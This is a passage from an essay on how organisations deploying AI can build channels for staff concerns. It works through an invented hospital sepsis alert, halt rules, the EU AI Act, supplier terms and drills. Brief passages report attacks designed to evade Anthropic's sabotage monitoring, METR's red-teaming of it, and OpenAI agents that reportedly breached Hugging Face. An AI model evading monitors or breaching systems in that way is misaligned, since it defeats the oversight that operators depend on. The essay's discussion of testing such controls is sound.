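Kozlovski argues that neither Veluwenkamp's proposal nor the ordering by distance solves this, because normative reasons are often the ones that leave a choice open, and scoring each reason's distance would need a common unit that may not exist. The criticism of the ordering seems too strong, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only relative position matters, and people can rank things without a unit. But a ranking still doesn't help choose between two reasons at the same distance, such as those of the two doctors.

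Kozlovski describes two ways of choosing in such cases, and leaves it to later research whether they suit AI systems. One is to give a vague standard a more precise meaning, for instance by fixing how many false alerts are too many. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. The director could commit the hospital to sparing dialysis patients the fluid, even if that means a few slower responses. Members could then cite that commitment against a later alert with the same fault. So a channel is useful even where the reasons don't settle the choice, because a person who has heard them decides, instead of leaving the choice to the supplier's default setting.

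### One response or a capacity

A hospital that corrects its alert once may not be able to do it again. Perhaps the analyst heard about the problem from a friend on the kidney ward, and no reports will reach him after she leaves. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard of an understandable pattern, something is badly wrong with a hospital that would act on a report of three endangered patients but ignore a report of thirty, even if the report of three led to a correction.

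A channel is a standing arrangement that sets who may raise a concern, who must answer it and who makes the change. The same rules apply to the next member and the next fault, so a channel that people demonstrably use is better evidence that the system can respond to reasons than any single correction.

The reply only partly succeeds. Fischer and Ravizza think that a person who can react to one reason can react to all of them. Even if they are right, the same isn't true of most organisations, which send different reasons to different departments with different budgets. The US Navy supports a sailor who halts a launch but is reluctant to hear that a ship isn't ready. A hospital might change a threshold the same afternoon but never act on a reason that means paying the supplier. So an organisation should have to show a regular pattern in acting on reasons as well as in recognising them.

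Organisations can also lose the capacity without anyone deciding to give it up. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a literature review that reports no new measurements, describes how design choices on an operator's screen gradually become standard procedures and training, which then return to the operator as prompts to confirm. Operators keep the formal responsibility but may lose any practical chance to interrupt, dissent or read the situation differently. The hospital's menu of override reasons could go this way if, after some years of using it for convenience, staff came to assume that a reason missing from the menu isn't valid. The review recommends judging tools that manage operators' workload on whether operators can still exercise moral judgement, as well as on performance.

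Fischer and Ravizza's other condition is that the way of deciding must be the person's own, which rules out someone who acts under manipulation or brainwashing. This condition is hard to apply to organisations that change only under compulsion, as the Australian government did over Robodebt, long after Colleen Taylor's warning. If the system includes the courts, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's wide definition allows, then the larger system eventually responded to a good reason, even though the department had not.

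OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a harder case, because two state attorneys general have made it difficult for the company to abolish. It would be strange to hold this against the company, since people also acquire habits from parents, teachers and the law, and those habits are still theirs if they keep acting on them unsupervised. How an organisation treats a channel once it becomes expensive seems a better test of ownership than where the channel came from. Ford's finance department questioned the cost of the team leaders who responded when workers pulled the cord in Dearborn, which suggests that the company had borrowed Toyota's mechanism without making it its own.

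### Three reasonable people and an inconsistent committee

A committee can fail to respond to reasons even when each of its members responds to them well. Suppose three people vote on whether to exclude dialysis patients from the alert. All three agree that the hospital should exclude them if, and only if, the alert is usually wrong about these patients and nurses can monitor them by hand instead.

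| | Is the alert usually wrong about them? | Can nurses watch them by hand? | Exclude them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of nursing | Yes | No | No |
| Analyst | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting procedure can guarantee a group a complete and consistent set of answers to several connected questions if it allows members any consistent set of views, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way.

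The kidney nurse has now persuaded a majority on every point in dispute, but the alert still fires and she has nothing left to argue.

The committee could vote only on the two conditions and let the decision follow, which would exclude the patients. Or it could vote only on the decision, which would keep the alert as it is. This would avoid a contradiction, but no reason for keeping the alert would have majority support. Suppose that each member judges each condition correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If both conditions hold, voting on the conditions produces the right decision 61% of the time, against 49% for voting on the decision. If only one holds, voting on the decision does better, at 89% against 83%. Voting on the conditions therefore suits an organisation that worries more about ignoring good reasons than about making needless changes.

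A veto over the final decision doesn't help, because if the head of nursing blocks the exclusion, the record still shows that the committee thinks both conditions hold. If every member instead had a veto on every question, the committee would accept only what all three accept. It could no longer contradict itself, but here it would accept neither condition and reach no decision, so the alert would keep firing.

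Giving each question to the person who knows most about it works better. The kidney doctor decides whether the alert is wrong, and the head of nursing decides whether the wards can cope without it. The committee then keeps the alert because nobody is available to watch the patients. That decision is consistent, and the nurse can respond to it by asking for the staff. This approach is close to the deference to expertise that Weick and Sutcliffe recommend. It has the same weakness, since the answer is only as good as the chosen expert.

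A duty to give written reasons, like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, exposes the contradiction, because whoever drafts the reply to the nurse can't honestly explain the decision from the votes and has to send the matter back to the committee. The duty doesn't determine which vote the committee should change, and members who want to keep the alert may change their minds about one of the conditions. But they then have to say so in writing, where the nurse can dispute it and the next objector can quote it.

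### A named person who heard the reason

A single director who decides alone avoids the dilemma, provided that his own views are consistent. Naming a decider also helps greatly with tracing, which failed in the invented hospital because the nurse understood the flaw but the director was accountable for the alert. Once she has explained the flaw and he has understood it, he has both the understanding and the accountability, whatever he decides. If he refuses to change the alert, it runs as before, but someone who knows what is wrong with it now has to defend it.

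Tracking alone may not identify that person. Veluwenkamp points out that on some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, a reason for one person is a reason for everybody. Harm to a dialysis patient would then be a reason for the nurse, the analyst, the supplier and a passer-by, so the alert's response to it would not show who was responsible for the alert. Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles make certain reasons theirs in particular. The nurse's role gives her reasons to do with the patient in front of her, and the director's role gives the director reasons to do with the alert's effects on every ward. They accept that this limits the theory to cases in which someone has such a role, but a channel that ends with a named official provides one.

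Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager, Herbert, who rejects a Black woman's application on the advice of accredited software that he doesn't know is biased against Black women. Herbert isn't to blame, he can't explain why the software gave that advice, and the rejection doesn't reflect his values. If a colleague had shown him the bias beforehand, he could not have pleaded ignorance, and rejecting her anyway would have revealed something about him.

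The decider's reply also matters. Kozlovski imagines software that recommends giving an organ to one of two patients when the reasons don't settle the choice. A doctor can't justify the recommendation by naming one factor in that patient's favour, because other factors favoured the other patient. The director's refusal is similarly incomplete if he writes only that the alert catches emergencies. He also has to explain why he accepts the harm to dialysis patients for that benefit, or admit that the reasons left the matter open and he had to choose.

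Once the director hears the reason, he can no longer plead ignorance, so he may quietly prefer that nobody tell him. Baum and colleagues propose that people who set the terms for an AI agent must answer for what it does even when they aren't at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Under that standard, a director would gain little by staying ignorant. Without it, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls the "moral crumple zone". In the hospital that would be the nurse, whether she gave the fluid or withheld it. A dated record of what she reported, and to whom, would protect her. The hospital will need the same record when the director retires, because his successor will answer for the alert from her first day and won't know about the flaw until someone tells her.

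## How an organisation that deploys AI could build these channels

A record of the nurse's report will help the next dialysis patient only if someone has to act on it. So the invented hospital needs rules about who may stop what, who must answer and by when. The rules in the table are a proposal, and the time limits are guesses that a real hospital would have to adjust to its staffing.

| What stops | Who may stop it | What runs in its place | Who must answer, and when | Who may restart it |
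|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fluid order for one patient | Any nurse or doctor treating the patient | The rapid-response team still comes, and a doctor chooses the treatment | The analyst reads the reason within one working day | Nobody needs to, because the next alert brings a new order |
| The fluid order on one ward | Any nurse or doctor on the ward | The alert still pages the team, and a doctor decides about fluid at the bedside | The senior doctor on duty, within an hour | The senior doctor on duty |
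| The whole alert on one ward | The charge nurse and a doctor together | Nurses score patients by hand every four hours, and hourly if they look unwell | The medical director or a deputy, within an hour | The medical director |
| The whole alert everywhere | The senior doctor on duty and the analyst on call together | Hand scoring on every ward, with extra staff | The medical director or a deputy, within half an hour | The medical director, after a test on past patients |

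Stopping the whole alert takes two people because it leaves patients without a warning. Suspending the fluid order is much less risky, since the team still comes and a patient who needs fluid gets it as soon as a doctor says so. A mistaken suspension could still delay fluid for a patient with sepsis by several minutes, so the senior doctor has to review it quickly. If each of 30 wards suspended the order once a month, that doctor would get about one call a day.

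If nobody answers in time, the fluid order stays suspended. Leaving the whole alert halted is more dangerous, because tired staff are then scoring patients by hand, so the call goes to the next person on a list every half hour until somebody answers.

The suspension has to work in the ordering software, because a notice asking doctors to ignore the order would leave it on the screen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI that writes software, between an effective gate and an advisory review that can record a rejection but leave the rejected action possible.

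The person who decides also tells the nurse the decision and the reasons for it on the same day. A general office could easily forget to tell her, and she needs to be able to ask that person questions.

### The nurse's concern, hour by hour

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:10 | The alert fires on a patient just back from dialysis. The nurse refuses the fluid order, and the screen asks what the alert has got wrong. She types that he is on dialysis, that his creatinine is always high and that fluid could end up in his lungs. |
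| 14:20 | The rapid-response team examines him, and its doctor treats his low blood pressure without the standard fluid. |
| 14:30 | The nurse has three more dialysis patients, so she suspends the fluid order on her ward. The software stops offering it and messages the senior doctor on duty and the analyst. |
| 15:15 | The senior doctor rings her, accepts the reason and extends the suspension until the medical director decides. |
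| 17:00 | The analyst finds 168 alerts on dialysis patients in the past year. Twelve led to a transfer or urgent treatment, and 156 led to neither. |
| Wednesday 10:00 | The director reads one page with the nurse's own words, the analyst's counts and the doctor's opinion. He rings the nurse with questions. |
| 11:00 | He decides to keep paging the team for dialysis patients, to hide the standard fluid order for all of them, and to ask the supplier to correct the score. |
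| 15:00 | The analyst has tested the change on last year's records, and it goes live. |
| 15:30 | The director tells the nurse what he decided and why. |

The change takes about 25 hours, but the nurse's own ward is protected after 20 minutes. She needs only a reasonable belief about her ward to take the first step, and the analyst supplies the figures she could not collect herself.

The screen's question does a lot of the work here, since a menu would probably have recorded only "not clinically indicated" again.

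The director could reasonably have decided otherwise. The team now answers 14 pages for each real emergency among dialysis patients, which an intensive-care doctor might think worthwhile even as the team comes to resent it. If the director had refused to hide the order, he would have had to write down why. The nurse could still have refused the fluid for each patient and asked for a review by people outside the director's office, as staff at the US nuclear regulator can.

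At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the first hour would go the same way. The suspension would then last until the analyst and the director came to work, which would do little harm because the alert would still page people.

The design as a whole is untested, but organisations have tried most of its parts. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" with similarly graded halts. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

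| Part of the design | Where people have tried something like it | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the spot can halt | Aircraft carriers, oil platforms, car plants | Hazards there are easier to see |
| Somebody outside the ward answers | Martha's Rule in England | No comparison yet with wards that lack it |
| Written reasons lead to new rules | Vanderbilt's alert programme | No comparison group |
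| A short deadline for a written answer | The US nuclear regulator | Two trial cases |
| The halt stands until someone clears it | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | No published count of pauses |
| Halts of different sizes | MuleSoft's product | Only the company's own description |

Other deployers would need different fallbacks. If a recruiter notices that software rejects everyone with a career gap, she can suspend automatic rejections for one vacancy while people read those applications. Nobody is in physical danger, so her manager could have a day to answer instead of an hour. But a rejected applicant usually never learns that anything went wrong, so the firm also has to have people review the applications the software has already rejected.

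### What EU law requires

If the hospital were in the European Union, the AI Act would give parts of this design a legal basis. The Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess it. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, this is true of the vast majority. A simple points score whose rules people wrote may not count as AI under the Act.

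Article 14 deals mainly with how the developer, which the Act calls the provider, builds the system. According to the text on activeMind.legal, the people who oversee the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider may also identify oversight measures for the deployer to put in place, according to the text at Mishcon de Reya. The alert's supplier therefore has a large influence on what the hospital's staff can stop.

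Article 26 covers the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system on the basis of the supplier's instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months;
- tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the system, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk as the Act defines it;
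- report serious incidents immediately, first to the supplier;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at work.

The duty to suspend fits the nurse's case well, because she was objecting to what happens when everybody follows the instructions. But the duty starts only when the deployer has reason to think there is a risk, and the article doesn't make clear whether a nurse's knowledge counts as the hospital's. A court might well hold that it does, but until one rules that way, a hospital that never hears its nurses' concerns could claim it had no reason to think there was a risk.

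Article 26 also leaves the hospital to set any time limit in hours for acting on a concern, and to decide whether staff in general have a right to halt anything. The hospital must also decide what should run in the system's place, whether only part of a system can be suspended, and whether anyone has to tell the person who spoke up what happened.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed both articles without changing their wording.

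| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring software | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

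A private hospital that installed its alert in 2027 might never owe these duties. The exemption also gives suppliers a small reason to avoid redesigning older products, though correcting one weight in a score would probably not count as a significant change. The regulation does add Article 26 to what the Commission's guidelines must cover, and the Commission could use them to specify how fast a deployer should act and whose knowledge counts.

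Medical devices may be taken out of the Act's ordinary high-risk rules before those rules apply to them. The European Parliament was considering such a change in March 2026. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper, objected that the devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful obligations. The Omnibus left them under the ordinary rules, but a separate revision of device law reopens the question. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, for a position that would remove requirements found in both laws and ask the Commission for rules adapted to medical AI. The committee also wants rules on human oversight for health institutions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before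 negotiations with the member states. A hospital that waits for the final law before writing its own rules could wait for years.

### When only the supplier can make the change

The director could hide the fluid order because the hospital controls its ordering software. If only the supplier can correct how the score weighs creatinine, and the correction takes 12 weeks, staff would see about 36 wrong fluid orders in that time at three wrong alerts a week. If nurses caught nine in ten, about four patients would get fluid that could harm them. Hiding the order from Wednesday afternoon would cut the expected number of wrong orders to less than one. The hospital can therefore get most of the protection without the supplier.

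Most hospitals would do better to leave the score unchanged and limit what it can trigger than to rewrite it themselves. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. The European Union softened this in the Omnibus by obliging the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing. That would help a large university hospital with its own engineers.

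There may be another company further back, if the alert runs on a general-purpose AI model that its supplier licenses. The Omnibus requires these two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and assistance the supplier will get. Article 26 doesn't give the hospital a similar agreement, so it should ask for one when it has the most bargaining power, which is before it signs. These terms are proposals:

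- **Switching off.** The hospital may stop the system, or any part of it, without the supplier's consent. It pays no fee while a safety halt lasts, because a fee would be a reason to end the halt early.
- **Local limits.** The hospital can exclude a group of patients or hide an automatic order without waiting for a new version.
- **Answers.** The supplier names a person who receives safety reports. That person acknowledges a report within one working day, and within ten gives a decision with reasons.
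- **Other customers.** When the supplier confirms a fault, it tells every customer that uses the same score.
- **Updates.** The supplier announces each new version in advance and keeps the previous one available.
- **Speaking freely.** Staff may discuss faults with the supplier's engineers, with regulators and with other hospitals.

The named person matters because without one a warning can sit unread, as OpenAI's email to the Australian government did in an inbox for tip-offs. Staff also need to be able to reach that person directly. If the nurse's reason has to go through the purchasing department, the supplier may receive only a complaint about too many alerts.

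The supplier may have a good reason to refuse a change. Giving creatinine less weight could make the alert miss failing kidneys at hospitals with no dialysis ward, and the supplier can see data from all of them. In that case, an option that each hospital can switch on would be better than a new score for everybody. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms alone, which is a reason to buy jointly with others.

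### What to measure

The hospital can't tell from the absence of complaints whether any of this works. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises organisations to record and analyse overrides and to feed patterns of disagreement back into monitoring, training and updates. Neither of the two articles describes such a feedback loop. Five measures would cover the rest of the route.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
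|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | Written concerns per 100 staff, by ward and job | More may mean worse software or more trust |
| Time to answer | Hours until a written decision with reasons, including the slowest tenth | Quick refusals improve it |
| Share that changed the system | Changes whose record cites the concern | Easy requests improve it |
| False stops | Halts where the investigation found no hazard, and the hours lost | A target of zero teaches people not to call |
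| Retaliation | Pay, shifts and departures of people who raised concerns, compared with similar colleagues | Small numbers hide a real effect |

A hospital that responds only to rank can still report a high share on the third measure, so managers should also look at who raised each concern. To test for this, someone outside the hospital could grade a sample of concerns with the names and job titles removed. If nurses and surgeons raised equally good concerns, but the hospital acted on 30% of the nurses' and 70% of the surgeons', it is probably responding to who raised them.

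Retaliation is the hardest to detect. If 40 people raised a concern last year and one in ten staff leaves in a normal year, about four of them would leave anyway. Chance alone would produce six or more departures about one time in five, so six would be weak evidence of retaliation. The hospital would need several years of data, or interviews with everyone who left, which someone outside management should conduct.

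### Planting a fault

A drill tests the channel without waiting for a patient to come to harm. The analyst adds a harmless fault to the live alert, so that it lists "age over 75" as a reason for a 40-year-old's score while the score stays correct. The hospital records how long it takes someone to notice, the concern to reach the director and the analyst to receive an order to fix the fault. One person who knows about the drill can end it at any time.

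A simpler version doesn't test whether staff notice the fault. The hospital tells one nurse about the fault and asks her to report it in her own words, without telling the people who receive the report that it is a test. This would quickly expose a hotline that goes to voicemail, like the one Mark Graban found.

Suppose someone takes nine days to notice the planted fault, the report reaches the director in three hours, he decides in a day, and the correction takes six weeks. Training staff to speak up would hardly shorten that total. The hospital should ask why a one-line correction needs six weeks, and whether it could hide the faulty message in the meantime.

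A single drill is weak evidence that a channel works, since a channel that fails half the time still passes half its drills. Repeated drills are better evidence, because such a channel would pass four in a row only about 6% of the time. The drills should also use different faults. Anthropic did something similar when it tested its automated monitoring for sabotage by AI. According to Axios, half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. Testing with just one of those eight would have made the monitoring look perfect. METR, an outside organisation, then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about, so a hospital might ask nurses from elsewhere to choose its faults. Anthropic was testing software, though, and it is still unclear whether planted faults make hospital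 staff better at catching real ones.

Drills also take up staff attention, and someone who learns that the fault she reported was fake may hesitate to report the next one. The hospital should announce that it runs a few drills a year, thank anyone who reports a fake fault, and never discipline anyone for missing one.

### Deference, speed and competition

These channels depend on people noticing faults, and people often trust a machine over their own judgement. The AI Act calls this automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust in AI outputs. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for reducing it is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. The Omnibus has also weakened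 a general duty on staff training, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

Knowing about the bias probably doesn't help a charge nurse much, since she still can't tell which alert is wrong. A hospital could do more by having nurses record their own assessments of a few randomly chosen patients on routine rounds, before the score appears. This would show how often their assessments differ from the score, whether or not anyone complains, and keep nurses in practice at judging patients without it. It would take a minute or two per patient, and the hospital must never delay an actual alert for it.

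AI agents can also act too quickly for people to intervene. A nurse has minutes before the fluid goes in, because a person has to carry out the order. An AI agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions during a 30-minute deadline for clearing an alarm. Axios reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time, but the team would not have had it if the attack had been faster or the monitoring had missed it.

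A deployer can instead make the agent wait for a person's approval before any action that is hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting records or ordering a drug. Suppose the agent takes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour run, 2% of them are of this kind, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking those 58 or so actions would take roughly two hours, while checking every action would take 96 hours. The waiting rule doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the agent, but somebody has to list the dangerous actions correctly, and a series of harmless-looking steps may still add up to harm.

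These designs deal least well with competition. The hospital loses almost nothing by hiding a fluid order for a day, but an AI company that pauses a training run may lose much more. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which companies use their best models to automate their own research and the leaders pull further ahead. The paper adds that companies may increasingly keep such models for internal use. It recommends an internal oversight board and a separate team to supervise these uses. A worried researcher would then have someone to go to, although the company would presumably choose the members of both groups.

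An organisation loses less from each pause when the halt is smaller. Common rules also help, because a duty like the one in Article 26 applies to a hospital's or recruiter's competitors too. Neither is likely to be enough for a company racing to train the next model unless its rivals accept the same limits.

### Blame without power

The hospital could satisfy Article 26 on paper by naming the kidney nurse as a human overseer. The supplier's terms might say that clinicians make the final decision, while the hospital's protocol tells her to follow the alert. She would then be blamed for not overriding the alert if she gave the fluid and the patient was harmed, and for breaking the protocol if she withheld it and the patient turned out to have sepsis. Yet she can't change the alert, the protocol or the contract.

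This arrangement also falls short of the law's wording, because overseers must have the necessary authority and support. One of the section headings in Jarmak gives a good rule for avoiding it: assign responsibility only where control exists. Before naming anyone as an overseer, the hospital could check that she can:

1. see what the output is based on;
2. take enough time to judge it;
3. refuse it without asking permission;
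4. stop the same thing from happening to the next patient.

If she can't do one of these, the person who could make it possible should be accountable for the result. A nurse who gets 60 alerts in a shift and spends five seconds on each fails the second check, and the manager who set the number of alerts is accountable for that. The suspension rule gives the nurse the fourth power for her own ward.

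A further rule would pass responsibility for a fault from person to person along with the deadlines. It seems to be new, so it is only a proposal. Once the nurse has written down her concern and the reason for it, she is no longer responsible for the fault. The senior doctor is responsible for the next hour, and then the director is until he decides. If the supplier misses its ten-day deadline, it has broken the contract, but the hospital must still keep patients safe in the meantime. Ignoring a concern would then be risky for the person who owes the answer, whereas at the original hospital it was risky only for the nurse and her patients.

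Staff might log every small worry to protect themselves, which would create more reports than the director could handle. Requiring a reason and a requested change would stop some of this, and the analyst can group reports about the same fault. The rule also can't bind a court or the body that licenses nurses.

The hospital should not punish the nurse for not using her right to suspend the order. Pledges to stop unsafe work carry a similar risk, because workers can be punished for not stopping it. The nurse may have been looking after six patients when the alert fired and never had time to think about creatinine. If the hospital asks only why she didn't press the button, it won't learn why the alert was wrong.
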